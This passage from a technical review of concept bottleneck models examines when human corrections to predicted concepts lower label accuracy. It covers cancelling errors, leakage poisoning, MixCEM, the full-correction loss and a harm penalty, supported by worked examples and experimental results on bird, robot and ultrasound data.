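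Skin images as such don't seem to explain why only one training method gained from correction on SkinCon. The lesion task, Derm7pt, also uses skin images, and clinicians' concepts raised accuracy there by almost 15 points. Its label predictor learned from true concept values, as in the method that gained on SkinCon.

### Errors that cancel

A plain model with a perfect label rule and no leakage can also lose accuracy partway through correction. In the invented rule from the first section, the label is positive whenever $2c_1 + c_2 + c_3$ exceeds 2.5. Suppose the true concepts are (1, 1, 0), which score 3, and the concept predictor outputs (1, 0, 1). Two of the three concepts are wrong, but the score is still 3 and the label is right.

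| Corrected concepts | Values | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | right |
| $c_3$ | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | wrong |
| $c_2$ | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | right |
| $c_2$ and $c_3$ | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | right |

Correcting only the third concept makes the list of concepts more accurate but the label wrong. Correcting the second concept as well makes the label right again. Correcting the second concept first would have kept the label right after each correction.

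For any label predictor that adds up weighted concepts, the error in the score after correcting a set $S$ is the sum of the errors that remain:

$$s\big(\hat c^{(S)}\big) - s(c) = \sum_{i \notin S} w_i\,(\hat c_i - c_i)$$

Each correction removes one error term from the score. In the example, the two terms are −1 and +1, which cancel, so removing only the +1 leaves the score one point too low. This can happen only when at least two errors push the score in opposite directions, so a list with a single wrong concept is safe. Correcting every concept removes all the error terms, and a label predictor with the right rule then gives the right label.

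An average over many images can hide the effect. If someone corrects the three concepts in random order, expected accuracy on this image is 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1 after zero, one, two and three corrections. On the image in the first section, where the model started out wrong, it was 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On a test set with equal numbers of the two kinds of image, average accuracy would be 50%, 50%, 67% and 100%. The first correction leaves the average unchanged because it fixes a third of the wrong labels and makes a third of the right ones wrong.

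Choosing corrections that are likely to change the label doesn't prevent this. In a task with two classes, a label that starts out right can only flip to wrong. The selection rule can pick a harmful correction as easily as a helpful one because it has no information about which labels are already right. It may then pick the second concept, since correcting that one flips the label back, but only if the helper has time for another correction.

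### Combinations that never occurred in training

The same example can fail in another way if $c_2$ and $c_3$ stand for "wing is black" and "wing is brown", and every bird in the data has exactly one of those colours. The sum $c_2 + c_3$ is then always 1 for the true concept values, so the rule $2c_1 + c_2 + c_3 > 2.5$ gives the same labels as the simpler rule $c_1 = 1$. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the data favours either.

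The two rules can give different labels after a partial correction. If the model mistakes a black wing for a brown one, and a person removes "brown" without adding "black", the list becomes (1, 0, 0), which describes a bird whose wing has no colour. The simpler rule still gives the right label for this list, but the weighted rule gives the wrong one. The label predictor could not have learned how to handle this case, because no training example has a colourless wing.

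When the bird dataset uses species-level attributes, every image of a species has the same concept list. An independently trained label predictor is therefore trained on at most 200 different lists, out of $2^{112}$ possible ones, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$. A list that mixes predicted and corrected concepts will rarely match any of the 200. A linear label predictor still adds up the evidence sensibly, but a multilayer network can behave unpredictably on lists it wasn't trained on.

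After sequential or joint training, the unfamiliar lists are the corrected ones, because the label predictor has learned from many imperfect lists but never from the true values that a helper enters. For example, a soft model might have learned from probabilities between 0.05 and 0.9 for a faint attribute, and a correction then sets it to exactly 1 while other attributes stay at 0.3 or 0.6. Training with random corrections exposes the label predictor to such mixtures. The energy-based model is trained on mistakes instead. Following the model's original code, Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 20% of the concepts in 20% of the training examples before passing them to the part that predicts the label from concepts.

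The group corrections that Koh and colleagues used set all the wing colours together, which avoids leaving the wing with no colour. However, if half-corrected wings often misled the label predictor, group corrections should have done better than single ones in the 2023 bird tests, and they generally did worse. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of half-corrected wings, because single corrections also cover more parts of the bird. Isolating it would take two sets of corrections that give the same information, only one of which leaves the concept list consistent.

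### Photographs unlike the training data

Correction should be most useful on images unlike those a model was trained on. For example, a radiologist can often read a noisy X-ray that a network misclassifies. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this by correcting models on shifted images, such as photographs with random noise. With every concept corrected, a plain model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. A concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on the noisy images, even though it received the same true concept values for both.

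As in the *V-CEM* tests on noisy inputs, the embedding model does worse because a correction selects a vector computed from the noisy photograph, whereas in a plain model it supplies a constant. The extra information in the embedding model helps on ordinary images but becomes harmful on unusual ones, and a correction can't remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

They support this explanation with maps that place similar bottleneck vectors close together. Clean and noisy bird photographs form separate clusters on these maps, even after every concept is corrected. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, so the difference in accuracy after full correction is stronger evidence. Correction still raises accuracy on the bird photographs, though less than expected, so this failure is milder than those on the skin photographs and the robots, where accuracy falls.

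The robot task shows the same weakness with a different kind of shift. When the concept list names six foot shapes, 40% of the test robots have shapes that never occurred in training. Skirzyński and colleagues checked whether the embedding model's foot vectors still distinguish pointy from flat feet on these robots. A simple classifier trained on robots with the new shapes was right over 99% of the time. One trained on the original training robots was right for 90%, 58%, 30% and 48% of the new ones in four runs, where guessing would give about 50%. The vectors contain the answer, but in a form that a label predictor fitted to the old shapes can't use. Before any correction, the model was right on about 90% of robots with familiar feet and 71% to 83% of those with new ones.

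Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard that they call bounded intervenability. For any set $S$ of corrected concepts and any kind of test image, the model should do at least as well as the best classifier that receives only the corrected values:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{model corrected on } S\big) \;\geq\; \text{Acc}_{\text{real}}\big(\text{best guess from } c_S \text{ alone}\big)$$

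Under the rare-type rule for the robots, "Glorp" is still the best guess when any single concept is known, so accuracy after one correction should be at least 87.5%. In the table, the plain and embedding models are well above that, the probabilistic model only matches it, and the energy-based model is 4 points below it.

This standard conflicts with another aim. A model with an incomplete concept list needs extra information from the image to predict the label well, and that information must survive a correction to be of use. If it survives, it can also poison the prediction on a shifted image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to resolve this with a model called MixCEM, which splits each concept vector into a fixed part, $\bar{\mathbf c}_i$, and a part computed from the image, $r_i(x)$:

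$$\mathbf c_i = \bar{\mathbf c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

There is one such vector for "present" and one for "absent". The entropy of the predicted probability, $H(\hat p_i)$, is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the model becomes certain. At a probability of 0.99, the vector keeps 92% of the part from the image, at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. Concept predictions are noticeably less certain on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones, so the formula shrinks the image's contribution when that contribution is least reliable. A correction then inserts something close to a constant, as in a plain model. After training, the researchers rescale the probabilities to reflect the model's uncertainty. They report that MixCEM gains significantly more from correction than other models on both ordinary and shifted images, with complete and incomplete concept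 lists.

MixCEM depends on the model being unsure when an image is unusual. The model may still be confident on TravelingBirds, where each species appears against a new kind of background at test time. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that wrongly detects long legs, perhaps because long-legged birds often stand in water. A model that has learned this link could report long legs with 99% confidence for any bird in front of a lake, and MixCEM would then keep nearly all of the misleading part.

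In a plain model, the background should stop mattering once every concept is correct, because a species has the same recorded attributes in front of a lake or a forest. Until then, the background can still affect the prediction through any uncorrected concept. In the TravelingBirds tests, the joint model with a linear label predictor started at 51.8% accuracy and the version with decision trees at 47.9%. The tree version overtook the linear one after one corrected path, compared with three on ordinary photographs.

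The researchers suggest that the trees partly undo the link with the background. Rounding the trees' inputs to 0 or 1 would contribute to this. For example, if a lake raises the score for long legs from 1 to 4, the linear model's input changes but the trees' input stays at 1. The percentile rule may also limit the linear model's accuracy. It inserts scores typical of the training photographs among scores that the new backgrounds have shifted, so the corrected and uncorrected concepts no longer share a scale.

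## How common are harmful corrections, and can training prevent them?

In a 2026 test on bird photographs, researchers corrected a model's concepts in many random orders. In 91% of the orders, the model's average loss rose above its starting value at some point, even though its training had included a term meant to make corrections useful. An extra training penalty lowered the share to 51%. The rises were very small, and a later study found that the penalty works mostly by making the model respond less to corrections and start from slightly worse predictions. Both tests grew out of a dispute over whether information leakage is harmful in itself.

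### When leakage might be harmless

Most researchers treat leakage as a flaw, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that accurate models need some leakage whenever the concept set is incomplete, because using only the true concept values would limit their accuracy.

The essay calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that a correction overwrites one part of a concept's representation, $\bar c_i$, and leaves a remainder, $r_i$, alone. In a model with a residual path, the remainder is the block of residual units, which all concepts share. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the remainders together (written $r$) keep everything that the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts:

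$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

The second condition, localisation, is that the information a true concept gives about the label sits in the part that a correction overwrites:

$$I(y; \bar c_i \mid r_i, \hat c_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the bar means "once these are known", and $-i$ stands for all concepts except $i$.

Suppose a bird model's concept list includes wing colour but not beak shape. Sufficiency requires the residual units to carry beak shape. Localisation fails if they also carry wing colour, because the label predictor could then get the colour from the residual units, and correcting the listed value might not change the predicted label. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (2026) calls this duplication concept-residual overlap and proposes models that reduce it.

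### Training on fully corrected concepts

To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to joint training. It is the label error after every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c, r), y\big)\big]$$

A weight $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ sets how much this full-correction loss counts. In a plain model, a very large weight turns joint training into independent training.

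The essay proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency. When $L_Y$ is the usual classification loss, the lowest value that the term can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the remainder are known:

$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c)$$

Training can't change $H(y \mid c)$, which depends only on the data, so it can lower the loss only by raising the information in $r$. The proof assumes that the label predictor can express the best rule and that a correction leaves $r$ unchanged.

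Localisation is harder to train for, because the mutual information terms are difficult to estimate. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it may arise anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading the wing colour from the unit where its true value always appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, a network with 22 designated units received no training signal to predict concepts, but the full-correction loss placed true concept values in those units. The units still learned to predict their concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8 (50 is chance), and correcting them raised label accuracy.

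The main evidence comes from the bird task with 22 of the 112 attributes. Before correction, an independently trained plain model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 residual units and the full-correction loss identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well (an AUC of 93.7, against 93.9). After many corrections, it passed the accuracy that the independent model reached with every concept corrected. Without the full-correction loss, correction did not raise the 500-unit model's accuracy.

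Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, which updates the residual units after each correction. With 500 residual units, accuracy on the 22-attribute task barely changed as they corrected more concepts unless they trained with the full-correction loss, in which case it rose strongly. In their standard version, which has 20 residual units, correction raised accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%, exceeding the 84.9% maximum for the true concepts alone.

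The essay also compares the five units with the largest weights in each model's label predictor for each species. The leaky model and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five on average, almost as many as two independent models that differed only in their random starting point (4.5). The leaky model therefore ranks the listed concepts much as an independent model does. A leaky model without the full-correction loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model. The comparison doesn't show how much the 500 residual units contribute together, and they probably supply most of the 26 points of extra accuracy before correction.

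The full-correction loss can't protect leaked information that a correction overwrites. On the animal photographs with only 9 of the 85 attributes, a plain soft model trained with the loss started out more accurate than the independent model, but its accuracy fell as the helper corrected concepts. The essay also doesn't cover unusual images, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had found that leaked information can mislead the label predictor even after correction. According to the essay, the two conditions describe only the representation. A label predictor can still ignore a well-localised concept, so the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a useful correction.

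### How a true value can make the label worse

Verghese and colleagues examined how badly a correction can go when the two conditions hold. Espinosa Zarlenga is also an author of their paper, so the exchange is partly a researcher testing an earlier proposal. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the change in expected task loss:

$$\eta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(\hat c^{(S)}, r), y\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(\hat c, r), y\big)\big]$$

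A positive value means the correction raised the loss on average. Endpoint harm is the value when $S$ contains every concept, and partial harm is the value when $S$ is smaller. Both are averages over images, so a correction with negative harm can still worsen some predictions, as the boosted scores in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* did.

They prove that harm can be as large as one likes while localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The proof constructs a small example. The label is the number $y = c + 3u$, where $c$ is a listed concept and $u$ is a hidden one. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the concept predictor gets $c$ wrong 10% of the time. The single residual unit doesn't store $u$ directly. It stores whether $u$ differs from the predicted concept, with $r = 1$ if they differ and $r = 0$ if they match. The label predictor decodes $u$ by comparing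 $r$ with the concept value it receives:

$$f(\hat c, r) = \hat c + 3\,|\hat c - r|$$

When the concept prediction is right, the label is right too. The table lists the four cases in which it is wrong.

| True $c$ | Hidden $u$ | True label | Predicted $c$ | $r$ | Label before correction | Label after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
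| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In each of these cases, correction increases the error in the predicted label from 1 to 3. It fixes $c$, but $r$ still refers to the old, wrong value, so the label predictor now decodes $u$ wrongly. The squared error rises from 1 to 9 in these cases, which make up 10% of the data, so the average loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

Localisation holds exactly because the predicted concept, once $r$ is known, gives one bit of information about the label, just as the true concept does on its own. Sufficiency falls short because $r$ reveals $u$ only when the concept prediction is right. With 10% errors, the shortfall is 0.47 bits out of 1, so sufficiency is not close to holding. With 1% errors, the shortfall is only 0.08 bits, but changing the 3 in the label to a 9 keeps the harm at 0.8. For an error rate $p$ and a multiplier $b$, the harm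 is $p(b^2 - 1)$, so it can grow without limit while the shortfall shrinks.

Correction does harm in this example only by making the errors larger. The model gets 10% of the labels wrong both before and after correction, so an accuracy curve would be flat. The example also uses an awkward residual unit. The input reveals $u$, so a unit that stored $u$ itself would allow a perfect label after correction, and the full-correction loss would push training towards that solution. The theorem therefore confirms the essay's warning that the conditions are no guarantee, but it isn't evidence that the loss fails.

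### A penalty on each harmful step

With many concepts, the full-correction loss has a different weakness. It trains the model for the moment when every concept is right, whereas a person will usually stop after a few. Verghese and colleagues add a second term for the states in between. Let $\ell_S$ be the label loss on one training example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and let $i$ be the next concept to correct. The term is

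$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\ 0\big)\big]$$

The penalty equals the rise in loss caused by a correction step, or zero if the loss stays the same or falls. For each training batch, the researchers draw five such steps at random points along random correction orders. The penalty can adjust the residual units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

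They tested both terms on artificial data with five listed concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. Without either term, 84% of correction orders passed through a harmful state. The full-correction loss removed endpoint harm but left partial harm. Adding the step penalty reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, though the penalty alone controlled endpoint harm less well.

### Eighty concept sets on bird photographs

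For the birds, the researchers drew 80 sets of 50 attributes from the 312 that crowdworkers marked on each photograph, without a majority vote. To measure how informative each set was, they trained a linear classifier on its 50 true values and divided the classifier's loss by the loss from guessing based only on how common each species is. The ratios ran from 0.60 to 0.86, so even the best set removed only about 40% of the loss.

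Every model received image features from CLIP, whose weights stayed fixed. A linear layer predicted the 50 concepts, another produced 32 residual units, and a third predicted the species from both. For each set, the researchers trained one model without the extra terms, one with only the full-correction loss, and one with both terms. They corrected the concepts of all three in the same 512 random orders, one attribute at a time. An order counts as harmful if the average test loss at any intermediate point exceeds the uncorrected loss by more than 0.00000001.

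| Average over 80 concept sets | No extra term | Full-correction loss | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint harm | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | shown only in a plot |
| Largest partial harm | shown only in a plot | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful orders | shown only in a plot | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy before correction | 77.94% | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Squared error of concept predictions | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

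The full-correction loss made predictions safe once all concepts were corrected, but nine in ten correction orders still passed through a harmful state. The step penalty cut that share by 39.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Models with less complete concept sets showed more harm, although the association was modest.

The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency, since the count treats a rise in loss of a millionth the same as a rise of a tenth. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. For a typical concept set, the largest rise in any of the 512 orders was 0.0054, which would lower a probability of 50% to 49.7%. With both terms, the largest rise would lower it only to 49.98%, so the remaining 51.4% of harmful orders do almost no damage.

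The benefit of correction is also tiny in this experiment. An endpoint harm of −0.0019 means that correcting all 50 concepts raises a probability of 50% to about 50.1%. The true concepts leave most of the uncertainty about the species unresolved, and the residual path already provides much of the information the label predictor needs. Corrections therefore have little effect on average in these models, whereas full correction removed nearly all the errors in the bird models with species-level attributes.

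### One kind of model, random orders

Verghese and colleagues tested only models with a residual path and a linear label predictor, so their percentages don't carry over to plain bottleneck models, concept embeddings or label predictors with several layers. Plain models can have harmful states too. Almudévar and colleagues saw the error rise when they corrected several concepts, but nobody has counted such states in the same way. The residual units in Verghese and colleagues' models also stay fixed during a correction. Updating them, as Marcou and colleagues do, might prevent the mismatch in the small example, but they plot accuracy averaged over random corrections, which doesn't show how many individual correction orders do harm.

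Random orders also differ from the way a person would work. Each of the 512 orders was the same for every photograph, whereas a person who starts with the most uncertain concept follows a different order for each bird. Shin and colleagues found chosen orders far more efficient than random ones. Chosen orders might avoid most harmful states, or they might reach them sooner because they favour the concepts that change the prediction most.

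Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that single corrections in random order can create implausible combinations, such as a wing that is both red and black, and that these may cause some of the partial harm. They also note that training with their penalty uses random steps, while a real helper would follow some policy. Testing the same 240 models with corrections made in order of uncertainty, and with whole groups of attributes corrected together, would show how much either point matters.

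### Less harm, but also less help

Harm is the difference between two losses, so it can fall without any improvement in the corrected predictions. A model that hardly responds to corrections does little harm, and a model whose uncorrected predictions get worse has an easier starting point to beat. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separated these effects by splitting the change in loss into two parts:

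$$\text{loss after} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{useful gain}$$

In this equation, harm is the average of the rises in loss on individual images, and useful gain is the average of the falls.

They first repeated the bird experiment with 80 newly drawn concept sets. The step penalty cut the share of harmful orders by 39.5 percentage points, almost the same as in the original study. They then compared the models' losses, which the original study had not reported. The models with the penalty had a higher loss in all 80 sets before correction, after partial correction and after full correction. The difference was about 0.011, or 0.005 after a standard adjustment to the models' confidence.

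The penalty lowered the measured harm only because it made the uncorrected predictions worse. Without the confidence adjustment, it reduced the largest partial harm by 0.0042. At the points where that harm occurred, the penalty raised the loss of the uncorrected predictions by 0.0111 and that of the corrected predictions by 0.0069. After the adjustment, the corrected predictions were about equally good with and without the penalty, so the worse uncorrected predictions explained the whole reduction.

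Lai and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy. In the model trained with only the full-correction loss, they multiplied every change that a correction makes to the species scores by a constant, typically 0.13. The rescaled model matched the penalised one on the largest partial harm and had a lower loss before, during and after correction, but 61% of its correction orders were harmful, against 45% for the penalised model.

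A separate test froze the uncorrected predictions and trained only the response to corrections, with and without the penalty. The penalised response kept 8.5% of the harm from first corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain, so the penalty reduced both by almost the same proportion.

One likely reason is that the penalty applies whenever a correction raises the loss on a single image, even if the average loss falls. Suppose a correction lowers the loss by 0.5 on each of three photographs and raises it by 0.2 on a fourth. The average falls by 0.325, so the step does not count as harmful, but the fourth photograph still adds to the penalty. If the label predictor responds half as strongly and the changes shrink in proportion, both the penalty and the improvement halve. In the model trained without the penalty, steps that lowered the average loss would have accounted for 40% of the penalty.

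The original experiment gave the penalty a weight of 100. At weights of 1 and 3, the loss after partial corrections stayed the same, but the models achieved only 10% and 28% of the full reduction in harm. At weights of 10 and above, the loss rose. Training on partially corrected examples with the ordinary label loss lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007 but never reduced harm.

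The embedding model that researchers gave extra training on corrections in 2023 shows a similar tradeoff on the bird data. Its share of harmful orders was 12.6 points lower than a standard embedding model's, but its loss after partial corrections was 0.012 higher, almost entirely because its loss was already higher before any corrections.

Lai and colleagues found that training that reduced the harm from corrections also reduced their benefit in medical images too. They trained embedding models to classify breast ultrasound images as benign or malignant from six features that experts had described, such as the margin of the lesion. One version minimised the average loss over the possible corrections of each image, and the other minimised the worst loss. The researchers gave both versions the same uncorrected predictions so that they could compare only the responses to correction. In all 21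 comparisons, worst-case training reduced the harm of partial corrections but reduced useful gain by more. When training and test images came from the same collection, harm fell by 0.008 to 0.039 and useful gain by 0.017 to 0.073.

The 21 comparisons share models and images, so they aren't independent. The concept predictions were also weak, and in one of the three collections they were less accurate for every feature than always naming the most common value. A separate test found a difference in the same direction, but its 146 patients were too few to rule out no difference. The starting predictions also matter, because one comparison reversed when both versions began from the worst-case model's predictions.
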